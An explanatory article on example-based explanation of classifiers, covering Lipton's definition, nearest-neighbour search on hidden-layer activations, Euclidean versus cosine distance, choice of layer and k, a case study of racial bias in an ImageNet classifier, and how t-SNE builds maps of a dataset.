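# Explanation by example: understanding a classification by comparing one instance with the rest of a dataset

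## What explanation by example means

Explanation by example accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by showing a person other inputs that the model treats as similar. Zachary Lipton gave the usual illustration in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model labels an image of a tumour malignant, a doctor asks why, and the answer is "because to the model it looks a lot like these other tumors", which the doctor can then examine. Lipton was trying to sort out what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable. He put explanation by example among the methods that draw information from a trained model, often without clarifying how it computes its answers.

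*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a literature review, lists record-based, instance-based and case-based explanation as synonyms for a broad family of example-based methods. Lipton's sense is narrower and covers only similar examples. The term "case-based" comes from case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting its solution.

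### From an image to a point in space

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "malignant" or "benign". Developers train it on inputs whose correct labels are already known, called the training set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its labels mostly match the known ones. In this report, the selected instance is the input whose label someone wants explained. It usually comes from outside the training set.

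Most of the classifiers at issue are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The first layer takes the input itself (for an image, the brightness of every pixel), and the last layer produces one score for each class. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for a particular input are called its activations.

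A list of numbers can serve as a set of coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and five hundred fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but that obeys the same arithmetic. An embedding is the list that a chosen layer produces for an input, read as a point in this way. The readout is the final step, which turns the last embedding into class scores. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write the whole arrangement as

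ŷ = g(f(x)),

where x is the image, f is the long stack of layers that produces the embedding z = f(x), g is the readout and ŷ is the predicted label. Current interpretability research on such models, they report, works mainly on z and g, and studies of f itself are at an early stage. Explanation by example fits that pattern. It takes f as given and looks at where f puts things.

Points have distances between them. The common choice is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line from one point to the other. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give the version that matters here:

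dist(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₂,

where h(x) stands for the activations of the last hidden layer. To compute it, subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Suppose, absurdly, that an embedding had only two numbers, and that the selected instance sat at (2, 1). A stored tumour image at (2, 2) would lie at distance 1, and another at (5, 5) would lie at distance 5. The network "treats" the image at distance 1 as the more similar, whatever the two pictures look like to a human eye.

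The nearest neighbours of the selected instance are the k examples closest to it, where the analyst chooses k. Researchers call this search k-NN. A cluster is a group of examples that lie closer to one another in the embedding than to the rest. The readout must distinguish the classes using only the embedding, so training tends to draw inputs of the same class together, though a cluster can still contain more than one class.

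### Lipton's definition

Lipton divides the things people call interpretability into two groups. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works. A model can be transparent as a whole, if a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, or part by part, if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The training algorithm can also be transparent, for instance if mathematicians can prove that it settles on a unique solution. Large neural networks do badly on the first and last of these criteria.

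Post-hoc interpretability has the more modest aim of drawing further information from a model after training. This information need not describe how the model computes its output. Lipton's main example is human explanation. Nobody can inspect how a person reaches a decision, and the person may explain it through a separate process, yet people find such explanations useful. The approach appeals to engineers because they can keep an opaque model without losing accuracy. Lipton also says that the division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability is a convenience and not absolute.

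Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, draw the line slightly differently. They recall an older distinction between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is a good one. They count post-hoc methods as the second kind, which supplies a rationale or evidence after the fact. This claims more for post-hoc methods than Lipton does, since any sort of information can answer his question, whether or not it amounts to a rationale.

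His definition of explanation by example stands in section 3.2.4 of the paper. Alongside its prediction, a model might report which other examples it "considers to be most similar". The recipe is short:

1. Train a deep neural network, or another model that learns a representation of its inputs, on the classification task.
2. Pass the selected instance through the trained model and record the activations of the hidden layers.
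3. Find the k examples whose activations lie nearest, and show them.

The verb "considers" is figurative. An ordinary neural network labels each input separately and never compares two inputs. An analyst compares them afterwards, using a distance measure that the analyst chose. *GFGE* (2026), an attempt at common definitions for the field, includes this separate step in its definition of post-hoc interpretability, which is the capacity to derive information about a trained model "using an additional analytic method".

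Lipton's paragraph does not specify the layer, the distance measure, the value of k, or where the "other examples" should come from. The training set is the usual source, but any collection of inputs works if an analyst can pass it through the network. Whoever receives the explanation must be allowed to see the examples. A hospital that explains one patient's diagnosis by showing ten other patients' scans has disclosed something about those ten, and *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a drawback particular to explanations that consist of data. Anyone who has the model but not the data also cannot use the method.

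### Where the idea came from

Lipton credits the method to *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (1999), a short medical informatics conference paper by Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues. A case-based system's prediction can be explained by showing the past case it used. Neural networks and decision trees don't use past cases when they predict, but Caruana and colleagues proposed a way to explain their predictions by example too. They used the trained model to measure the distance between cases, and searched the training set for the cases closest to the one being explained. They thought the approach suited medicine because doctors need to understand the predictions of complex models.

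According to Keane and Kenny, who surveyed this literature two decades later, the network predicted death from pneumonia. For each new patient, Caruana and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance between the patient's hidden-layer activations and those of every patient in the training set. The paper proposed this method but gave no detailed results on how well it worked and reported no trial with users, so later authors who cite it as the source of the method cannot also cite it as evidence that the method succeeds.

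Two researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology arrived at a similar scheme in the same year, and Keane and Kenny think their work is the more complete of the two. Shin and Park measured distance in the space of the original inputs and weighted each input feature by how much the network relied on it. One of their weightings, called sensitivity, sets a feature to zero, measures how much the network's prediction changes, and averages the change over the training set. Weighted input features let an analyst say that two patients are similar in age and blood pressure, whereas the hidden activations in Caruana's version show only how similar they are overall.

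Lipton's other precedents look similar but serve different purposes. One is word2vec, a 2013 model by Mikolov and colleagues that learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word by training to predict the words around it. The researchers listed the words whose vectors were nearest to a given word's vector to see what relationships the model had learned, not to explain a particular prediction.

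People also explain by example. Doctors often refer to case studies to support a treatment plan, and Lipton takes this as a sign that people accept analogy as justification. Lawyers use precedents in a similar way, but *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) points out that a lawyer in a common-law court cites similar cases that came out differently as well as ones that came out the same way, and argues from the contrast. On this account, an explanation should ideally address why one outcome was reached over another. A doctor citing a case study can likewise say which features of the old case carry over to the new patient and which do not. A k-NN search returns similar cases without any such argument, so the viewer has to supply it.

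### Neighbouring kinds of explanation

Several other methods could be used to answer the doctor's question about the malignant label. They are easily confused with explanation by example, especially the ones that also show her an image.

- A saliency map marks the regions of her own patient's scan where a change would most alter the model's output. It involves no other patient. Lipton warns that such a map is valid only locally, since shifting the input by a single pixel may produce a very different one.
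- A class prototype is a typical malignant tumour, chosen to represent its class. In most methods the doctor would see the same prototype whichever malignant scan she had asked about, while the nearest neighbours change with every selected instance.
- A counterfactual example is the closest scan to which the model gives a different label, here "benign". It tells her something about where the boundary between the two labels runs. Poché and colleagues restrict the choice to real scans from the training data; other methods generate an artificial one.
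- An influential training example is a scan whose removal from the training set, or whose reweighting in training, would noticeably change the model's output for her patient. It may look nothing like her patient's tumour.

The last of these is the most likely source of confusion, because both methods end by showing the doctor a few scans from the training set. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) builds example-based explanations from estimated influence, and cites earlier findings that the top of an influence ranking tends to fill with outliers, which score highly for many different inputs. A nearest-neighbour search need not return the same list, because it compares points in the finished model, whereas influence concerns what would have happened in training if the data had been different.

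### Nearness, reasons and understanding

A doctor who looks at the neighbouring tumours may take away any of three beliefs, and they need separate support.

The most modest claim is that the model places these scans close to one another in its embedding. Lipton's procedure shows this directly. Once the layer, the distance measure and the collection of examples are specified, anyone with the model and the data can calculate the neighbours and check them.

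A stronger belief is that the closeness of these scans accounts for the label. Lipton asserts this in his tumour illustration, where he uses the word "because", but not in his definition. The same discrepancy recurs in later literature. Keane and Kenny, describing a model that predicts house prices, interpret the display of neighbours as a claim that the model predicted a price because similar houses have similar prices. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for brain scans, defines example-based approaches as those that find training samples that "played a role in the prediction". A k-NN search on activations finds samples that are close, but it doesn't establish whether they played a role.

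The equation ŷ = g(f(x)) shows where the two beliefs differ. The nearest-neighbour search uses the same f as the classifier but replaces the readout g with a distance. Suppose again that a toy embedding has two numbers, and that the readout calls a tumour malignant whenever the first is above zero, ignoring the second. The selected instance is at (0.2, 9.0), so the model labels it malignant. A scan at (−0.2, 9.1) is only 0.41 away, but the model labels it benign. A scan at (3.0, 2.0) is 7.5 away, but the model labels it malignant for the same reason as the selected instance. The nearest neighbour is correctly identified in the embedding but is a poor guide to the label, because the distance depends heavily on the second number, which the readout ignores. Real embeddings are seldom this lopsided, but the method has no step that would reveal it if they were.

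Keane and Kenny's best example shows how persuasive the stronger reading can be. A network labels a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the search returns training images that are labeled 0 but look like a 6 to a person. These images may well have caused the mistake, but this is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by correcting or removing the images, retraining the network, and checking whether it still labels the 6 as a 0.

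Some classifiers label an input by taking a vote among its nearest neighbours, so a list of those neighbours shows how the label was computed. For every other classifier, Jonathan Dodge argues in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (2022), the same list implies a computation that never took place. He borrows the term soundness for the requirement that an explanation contain nothing but the truth, and conjectures that explaining by cases is a bad idea unless the classifier is a k-NN classifier or something like it. He says that cases describe a decision by giving its context, but do not justify it.

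David Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, answered that Dodge had criticized the weakest form of the method. Dodge's examples find similar cases by matching the features of people or drivers, with no guarantee that the model weighs those features in the same way. Leake distinguishes this from retrieval whose similarity measure is tied to the factors the model uses in its decisions. He argues that someone who wants to trust the system needs cases tied to its reasoning, while any accurate similar cases are enough for someone who only wants to trust an answer, provided that similar problems in that field have similar solutions.

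Leake's reply is persuasive about Dodge's examples but less persuasive as a general defence. A search on hidden activations counts as coupled, since the distances come from the model. But coupling comes in degrees, and the search in the toy case above is coupled to f but not to g. Dodge's demand for soundness seems right if the neighbours are given as the reason for the classification, but it is too strict if they are given only to show where the model places instances.

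The remaining belief is that seeing the neighbours helps a person understand what the model is doing. This depends on how the person interprets the examples as well as on the facts about the model. Poché and colleagues describe a case in which both examples are red and round. Although the examples are accurate, the viewer may wrongly conclude that colour made them similar when the model was responding to shape. Well before deep networks became common, Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, reported shortcomings in showing users only the nearest neighbour. If the retrieval draws on knowledge of the field that the user lacks, they won't see why the case is relevant.

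Even the nearest available example may differ a lot from the case being explained. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparables XAI* that an example which differs too much cannot faithfully represent how a model would decide the case. They borrow a remedy from estate agents' valuations, in which a valuer takes the sale price of a comparable house and adjusts it for differences such as extra floor area or poorer build. Zhang and colleagues do the same with the model's own predictions, changing the comparable house into the target house one attribute at a time and showing how the predicted price moves at each step. In their user studies, people given these adjusted comparables estimated more accurately than people given unadjusted ones. The result concerns prices and tables of attributes, and it does not carry over easily to hidden activations, where no one can name the attribute to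 adjust. It does suggest that part of explaining a case is accounting for how it differs from the example, which a bare list of neighbours does not do.

Showing neighbours can be useful even if it supports neither of the stronger beliefs. Lipton says a diagnosis model might inform a doctor by pointing to similar cases without showing how the model works. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* describes a system roughly like this. For each patient, it finds the ten nearest neighbours in a space built from several sources, including brain measurements and a neural network's relevance scores. It then shows how those ten people's cognitive test scores changed over up to six years of follow-up visits. A doctor could use this to think about prognosis. The display's value would depend much more on whether the ten resemble the patient medically than on whether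 they explain anything the network did.

### A warning about plausible explanations

Lipton cautioned against embracing post-hoc methods blindly, especially when developers tune them to satisfy subjective demands, because a developer might then, deliberately or not, optimise an algorithm to give plausible but misleading explanations. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where institutions have disguised racial or gender discrimination by attributing decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, which people readily accept as reasons.

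Explanation by example gives an analyst many ways to select persuasive examples. An analyst who dislikes the neighbours from one layer can try another layer, change the distance measure, or lower k from ten to three so that cases that contradict the classification no longer appear. Each choice is defensible on its own, but if the analyst makes them to win a doctor's approval, the result is a set of tumours selected for looking convincing. The selection is hard to doubt because every example is a real scan with a real label.

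This problem can arise without dishonesty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces it to standard training, which optimises a model for prediction and gives it no variables that both serve as an explanation and are tied to its output. According to the paper, post-hoc methods can succeed on such a model in principle, but the training does not guarantee it. Similarly, the definitions in *GFGE* describe capacities and leave fidelity to the model, causal validity and benefit to users to be evaluated separately.

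Lipton recommends that anyone who offers a post-hoc interpretation fix a clear objective and show evidence that the interpretation achieves it. For the malignant tumour, the evidence needed depends on what the doctor is meant to believe. If the objective is to report nearness, it is enough to state the layer, the distance measure, k and the source of the examples, and perhaps to show that the neighbours do not change completely when one of these does. If the objective is to give the model's reasons, somebody has to alter the training data or the embedding and see what happens to the label. If the objective is to help the doctor understand the model, the evidence has to come from doctors, for instance from a trial of whether those who see the neighbours are better at telling when the model is wrong.

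Authors have often skipped user tests. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results in early 2019 and read 90 papers in full. Among the papers they examined, they found fewer than five that adequately tested with users whether cases make a model more interpretable. More recent authors are clearer about what they have not tested. Schoenegger and Roth set themselves the narrow objective of measuring how well a few selected training documents jointly reproduce the training signal of the output to be explained. Several common ways of selecting the documents often did worse on this measure than picking them at random. They add that their experiments do not show that such explanations are useful to anybody, which would require dedicated user studies.

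## Finding the training examples nearest to one instance

Lipton's recipe leaves an analyst with several choices to make before anyone sees a neighbour. For a trained classifier, the full procedure is:

1. Choose a layer. Run every example in the dataset through the trained network and store that layer's activations, along with the example's recorded label and the label the network predicts for it.
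2. Embed the selected instance at the same layer and find the k stored examples nearest to it.
3. Show those k examples in their original form (the photograph, the scan, the paragraph), each with its recorded label, its predicted label and its distance.

Step 1 takes most of the computing time, but the analyst does it only once per model. Retraining changes the embeddings, so distances between activations stored before retraining and those computed after it are meaningless. If the selected instance is itself in the dataset, it is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and the analyst should drop it. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) runs the search at every layer of a network instead of one, and computes a credibility score from the neighbours' labels.

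### What to show beside each neighbour

A viewer needs both the recorded label, which shows what a person took the example to be, and the predicted label, which shows how the model classifies it. For example, a network might label a photograph "dog" when its three nearest neighbours all have the recorded label "cat". Going by the recorded labels alone, the neighbours contradict the prediction. If the network also predicts "dog" for all three, it is at least consistent, and the viewer has found a group of cats that it classifies as dogs. If it predicts "cat" for all three, the photograph and its nearest neighbours lie on opposite sides of a class boundary, which is a reason to doubt either the prediction or the distance measure. If she saw only the predicted labels, she would miss the first problem, because all three neighbours would be labelled "dog".

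The usual wording of such explanations doesn't make clear whether people or the model labelled the similar examples. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a model says it thinks an image is a cat because similar images it saw in the past "were also cat". Recorded labels can also be wrong. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images to which their method confidently gave a different label from the recorded one, and found a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9 and a photographed house number 5 recorded as a 1.

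The display should also show distances, but a raw distance means little on its own. In *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors*, Schneider (2023) measured how far test photographs lay from their three nearest training photographs in several networks. For correctly classified photographs, the average was 3.985 in one network and 1.434 in another, because the two networks produce numbers of different sizes. Within each network, the misclassified photographs lay slightly further out, at 4.099 and 1.565. An analyst can therefore judge whether a neighbour is unusually distant by comparing its distance with others from the same model.

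### Exact and approximate search

An exact search computes the distance from the instance's embedding to every stored embedding. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images. If the chosen layer produces 2,048 numbers per image, one search needs about 2.6 billion subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Searching takes more computation when the layer is larger or there are many searches. Papernot and McDaniel faced both problems, since their early layers had tens of thousands of activations and they searched every layer for every test input. They used locality-sensitive hashing, an approximate method that gives each embedding a short code, so that similar embeddings tend to get the same one. In a simple version, the analyst draws random lines through the origin of the space and builds each point's code from the side of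 each line it falls on. Two points in nearly the same direction from the origin fall on the same side of most lines. The program then collects the examples whose codes match that of the selected instance and ranks only those by their actual similarity to it.

An approximate search may miss a true neighbour that falls just across one of the lines dividing the data. This hardly matters when a program averages over 75 neighbours. It matters more when an explanation shows only three, because the missing example might have been the one with a different label. For explaining a single classification, an exact search is usually practical and therefore preferable.

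### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

The Euclidean distance between two embeddings a and b, written ‖a − b‖, is the straight-line distance introduced earlier. If each embedding has d numbers, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, meaning its distance from the origin. The sum on top is called the dot product. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings lie in the same direction from the origin, 0 when they lie at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. It takes no account of how far out either of them lies. A high similarity means a close neighbour, so the analyst sorts from the highest value down.

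The choice can matter a lot. In a small constructed example, the selected instance has the embedding (2, 1) and the training set contains five points.

| Training point | Recorded label | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | cat | 1.00 | 0.949 |
| B (3, 1) | cat | 1.00 | 0.990 |
| C (4, 2) | dog | 2.24 | 1.000 |
| D (1, 1) | cat | 1.00 | 0.949 |
| E (8, 4) | dog | 6.71 | 1.000 |

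The Euclidean distance between C and the selected instance is √((2 − 4)² + (1 − 2)²) = √5, or about 2.24. Their dot product is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and the product of their lengths is √5 × √20 = 10, so their cosine similarity is 10/10 = 1.

With k = 3, Euclidean distance returns A, B and D, which are all cats. Cosine similarity returns C, E and B, which are two dogs and a cat. Point E is the furthest of the five by Euclidean distance but ties for nearest by cosine similarity, because (8, 4) is (2, 1) multiplied by four. Although the network and the data are the same, a viewer would think "cat" the obvious label from the first list but lean towards "dog" from the second.

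Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank the examples differently only because the embeddings differ in length, so choosing between them means deciding whether length should count. If the analyst first scales every embedding to length 1, then ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b), and the two measures rank the examples in the same order. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) relies on this equivalence, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) on vectors already scaled to length 1.

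Cosine similarity also depends on where zero lies. Subtracting the average of the five training points, (3.6, 2), from all six embeddings leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged, but the cosine similarities become 0.98 for D, 0.89 for B, 0.85 for A and negative for both dogs, so the three nearest neighbours by cosine are now the three cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports a similar effect in a different task, matching single neurons to human concepts. Adding 1 to every activation ruined the performance of cosine similarity and left the other measures unchanged. The paper counts this as a flaw because the next layer can absorb a neuron's average activation into its constants, so that average has no functional importance. The same reasoning suggests that an analyst who uses cosine on activations should subtract the average first, or at least check whether doing so changes the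 neighbours.

Cosine distance is also not a true distance metric, as *Beyond L2* (2026) points out. Points C and E are different but have a cosine distance of zero, and a detour through a third point can be shorter than the direct route. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps add up to 0.59, while the direct step is 1. Some fast search programs skip examples on the assumption that detours are never shorter, so they would give wrong answers with cosine distance. The angle itself satisfies this assumption and produces the same ranking.

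The choice of measure also affects results on real networks. Hanawa and colleagues counted how often the top-ranked training example had the label that the model had predicted. On the last hidden layer, averaged over their experiments with images, text and tables, the rate was 0.888 for cosine similarity, 0.880 for Euclidean distance and 0.579 for the dot product, which some analysts use without dividing by the lengths. Their explanation for the dot product's low rate fits the constructed example. Point E has a dot product of 20 with the selected instance, twice that of any other point, because E is so long. If D were the selected instance, its dot product with E would be 12, but only 2 with itself. A few very long embeddings can therefore rank as "similar" to almost every instance.

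Schneider found a clearer gap between the other two measures. He mixed a network's output for an image with its outputs for the nearest training images and checked whether accuracy improved. In one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, neighbours chosen by cosine improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and neighbours chosen by Euclidean distance by 0.6. He attributes this to sparse data (50,000 images in at least 512 dimensions) and expects Euclidean distance to work better on larger datasets. His test measures how useful the neighbours are for prediction, which is only weak evidence of which list better describes what the network did. Neither measure accounts for how strongly the readout weights each number. *NObSP* (2026) applies cosine similarity to vectors of contributions computed for the predicted class instead. When the two measures return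 different neighbours, as in the cat and dog example, showing only one list hides a real ambiguity about which training examples are nearest.

### Which layer to use

Layers near the input respond to simple features such as colour and edges, so inputs that look alike on the surface have similar activations there. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, grouped the images of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) by their activations at several depths. At the earliest layer they examined, a cat and a frog were in the same group because they had similar outlines and greyish-green colouring. At the last layer they examined, each group mostly contained a single class, and sometimes only part of one, such as horses whose whole bodies faced one way. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021) reports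 that, of the five blocks of layers in its network, the second was best for sorting images by colour with a k-NN classifier and the fourth was best for texture.

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) measured this change in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*. For each of 1,000 test images, they found the nearest training image at several layers and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the share of matches rose from 0.328 at the first layer to 0.877 just before the final layer and 0.881 at the final one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose only from 0.962 to 0.998. Images of the same digit already look alike, so the nearest image's label usually matches the prediction even at the first layer. Papernot and McDaniel found the same trend in a network for traffic signs, where an image's 75 nearest neighbours had fewer distinct labels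 at each successive layer.

Yadav and Chaudhuri conclude that the last layer is the best place to search, but their measure favours that layer. The network computes its prediction from the last layers, so closeness there should match the prediction better than closeness anywhere else. A viewer may not learn much from these neighbours, though. Liu and Arık observed that nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer tended to share the selected image's class without looking much like it. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019) calls this a "meaning gap": retrieval systems have become good at returning neighbours with the right label, but these need not be similar in any way a person would recognise.

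Training helps to cause this. Schneider points out that a large enough network eventually classifies all its training examples correctly, and its final outputs for a given class become nearly identical, so distance can no longer separate one member of the class from another. He writes that deeper layers tend to give better results, but in his measurements the largest gains came from layers some way before the end. For one network on CIFAR-100, neighbours from the layer just before the readout improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and neighbours from a layer one block earlier improved it by 1.9. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) gives another reason to avoid the very last layer when some training labels are wrong. That layer is directly tied to the class scores, so the wrong labels are likely to corrupt it.

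Combining layers is a possible compromise. Liu and Arık compressed the activations of several layers and averaged the resulting similarities. In 316 trials, they asked 18 people to choose which of twelve training images was most similar to a test image. People chose an image found by the combined method 130 times, one of the nearest neighbours from the last hidden layer 56 times, and an image drawn at random from the test image's own narrow category 117 times. The network had learned only 20 broad categories, so its last layer probably captured few of the finer distinctions that people noticed.

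But neighbours that resemble the test example more closely can reveal less about what the model has learned. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged existing classes into two large ones, trained networks on these, and checked whether the nearest training example came from the same original class as the test example. With cosine similarity, the rate was 0.738 for all hidden layers joined together and 0.636 for the last hidden layer alone. They then repeated the search on an untrained network with random weights. If a ranking reflects what the model has learned, it should be unrelated to the ranking from the untrained network. This held for the last hidden layer. For all layers together, the two rankings correlated at more than 0.7 on some datasets, so much of the similarity was present before training. The neighbours looked better partly because the images were similar regardless of what the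 network had learned.

A late hidden layer is the sensible default for finding neighbours that explain a classification, because by then the network has discarded much of the information irrelevant to the task. It may still be useful to compare these neighbours with those from an early layer. If both layers give the same examples, visual resemblance alone might explain all the matches.

### How many neighbours, and from what data

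With Euclidean distance, the constructed example gives three cats at k = 3. The first dog, C, appears at k = 4, and at k = 5 the list is the entire dataset of three cats and two dogs, whatever the selected instance was. A small k can leave out examples of another class that are only slightly farther away, and a large k adds examples that have little to do with the case. At k = 1, distance doesn't determine the answer, because A, B and D are equally near and the computer would return whichever it stored first.

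Schneider's results illustrate the dilution for one network on CIFAR-100, where using the single nearest neighbour improved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and using eight improved it by 0.8. On CIFAR-10 the same kind of network showed no clear trend. The right k also depends on whether a program or a person will use the list. Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 for their automatic scores after trying different settings, but printed ten neighbours for readers to look at. An analyst who displays ten images could still report the label counts among the nearest 75.

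Only training examples could have shaped the model, so anyone who suspects that particular data caused a mistake has to search the training set. However, a network often reproduces its training labels almost perfectly, and then its predicted labels add almost nothing to the recorded ones. Liu and Arık built a simpler model to imitate their CIFAR-10 network. On the training images, the simpler model scored 1.0 for agreement with the recorded labels and 1.0 for agreement with the network's predictions, so the labels and predictions must have agreed with each other. On test images, the network was right 86.9% of the time.

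Held-out examples, which have recorded labels but played no part in training, therefore show more realistically how the model treats new inputs like the selected one. In Liu and Arık's case, the model would misclassify roughly one held-out image in eight, and a cluster of these errors around the selected instance would be a clear warning. But held-out sets are usually much smaller, so the nearest example may be further away.

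An analyst can also search data collected after deployment, such as last month's patients. These cases often have no labels yet, so the display can include only predictions. If four neighbours are predicted "malignant", the model is consistent but could be wrong. The search can still find other patients whom the same error might affect.

### The basketball photograph

Papernot and McDaniel applied the search to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. A ResNet, a widely used kind of image classifier, labels it "basketball". The example comes from work on racial bias in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017). Stock and Cisse found that about 55% of the training images in ImageNet's "basketball" class include at least one white person and 53% include at least one black person. They then selected images that the network still labelled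 "basketball" after ten steps of small changes designed to mislead it, and treated these as the most typical of the class for the model. Of these, 78% included a black person and 44% a white person. Among images that lost the label after one step, about 20% included a black person and about 90% a white person.

Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network labelled all the photographs of black people "basketball" and gave the other photograph in each pair a different label.

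Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer of a pretrained ResNet to find ten neighbours for the Obama photograph in the ImageNet training set. Seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, with both men and women among them. The basketballs were similar in colour to the football and were in the air, often near the top of the picture, so Papernot and McDaniel conjectured that the ball had been important to the prediction. When they cropped the football out of the photograph and ran the network again, the label changed to "racket". The neighbours were now white tennis players, both men and women, on green lawns. They wore white and held one hand in the air, much like Obama.

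Papernot and McDaniel took the neighbours only from the class that the network had predicted, which guaranteed that the labels would agree. We therefore can't infer anything from the fact that all ten of the original neighbours were basketball images, and the same goes for the tennis players. A search of the whole training set might have returned the same images, or it might have found nearer ones in another class.

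Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, give an example of what this kind of filter can hide. They trained a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and then gave it an 8, which it labelled 3. Shown alone, the nearest 3s would have seemed to support that label. But Stoica and colleagues also retrieve the nearest training images from every other class, and the 8 was closer to the 2s. Someone who sees both sets, with distances, has reason to suspect that the input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Adding the other classes takes little extra work, and it would have made the basketball display more informative.

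The racial make-up of the ten neighbours is weak evidence too. If about 53% of the images in the class include a black person, ten images drawn at random from it would contain seven or more such images over a fifth of the time. One would need many more photographs to conclude that skin colour had influenced the label.

The crop is better evidence, because Papernot and McDaniel changed the input and observed the effect on the output. The label changed although Obama's skin colour did not, so skin colour cannot have been enough on its own to produce "basketball". The ball is the obvious candidate for what made the difference, but cropping also alters the framing, and this was one crop of one photograph. Painting over the football alone would have isolated its effect more cleanly. Papernot and McDaniel offer the ball as an additional explanation that need not contradict the bias Stock and Cisse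 had found. Testing for that bias requires keeping the ball the same and changing the player, which the paired photographs come close to doing. Papernot and McDaniel got the idea of removing the ball from the neighbours.

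## Placing the instance on a map of the dataset

A list of neighbours shows only a few examples from the dataset. An analyst can instead draw the whole dataset as a scatter plot, with one dot per example, coloured by its recorded label, and mark the selected instance so that the viewer can see which group it falls in. Lipton classes such plots as visualization, a kind of post-hoc interpretability separate from explanation by example, but a marked plot also lets the viewer compare one instance with the rest.

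The plot shows where the instance sits in the dataset, which a list of neighbours does not. A list of ten neighbours labelled "malignant" looks much the same whether the selected scan lies deep inside a large malignant group, near its border with the benign scans, or among a few stray scans far from everything else. An accurate map would show at a glance which is the case. Maps can also turn up things nobody was looking for. As de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, researchers have used them to find mislabelled samples, duplicates, and clusters of retracted papers in collections of abstracts.

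A hidden layer produces hundreds of numbers for each example, but a dot's position on a plot can show only two. In general, no arrangement of dots in a plane can reproduce all the distances between examples, so the program that draws the map has to distort many of them. What a viewer can learn depends on which distances the program preserves.

### How t-SNE chooses the positions

The two most popular methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, and the newer UMAP. The t-SNE paper, which the journal Computo republished as *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), describes a way to preserve each example's neighbours on the map rather than the distances between examples. In the calculation below, xᵢ is the embedding of example i and yᵢ is its position on the map.

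1. For each example i, turn its distances to all the others into neighbour probabilities, which are high for close examples and almost zero for distant ones:
p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over every example except i.
2. Combine the two directions into one number for each pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of examples.
3. Scatter the dots on the plane and compute matching probabilities from their positions: qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹, divided by the sum of the same expression over all pairs.
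4. Move the dots, a little at a time, to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The cats and dogs from the previous section illustrate step 1. The selected instance at (2, 1) is at distance 1 from three cats, 2.24 from one dog and 6.71 from another. With σ = 1, each cat gets a probability of 0.32, the nearer dog gets 0.04 and the further dog gets almost zero.

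The width σᵢ differs from one example to the next. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the σᵢ that produces it at each example. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) measures how evenly the probability is spread. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. For the selected instance above, it is 3.4, which fits three close cats and one dog farther away. Typical settings are between 5 and 50.

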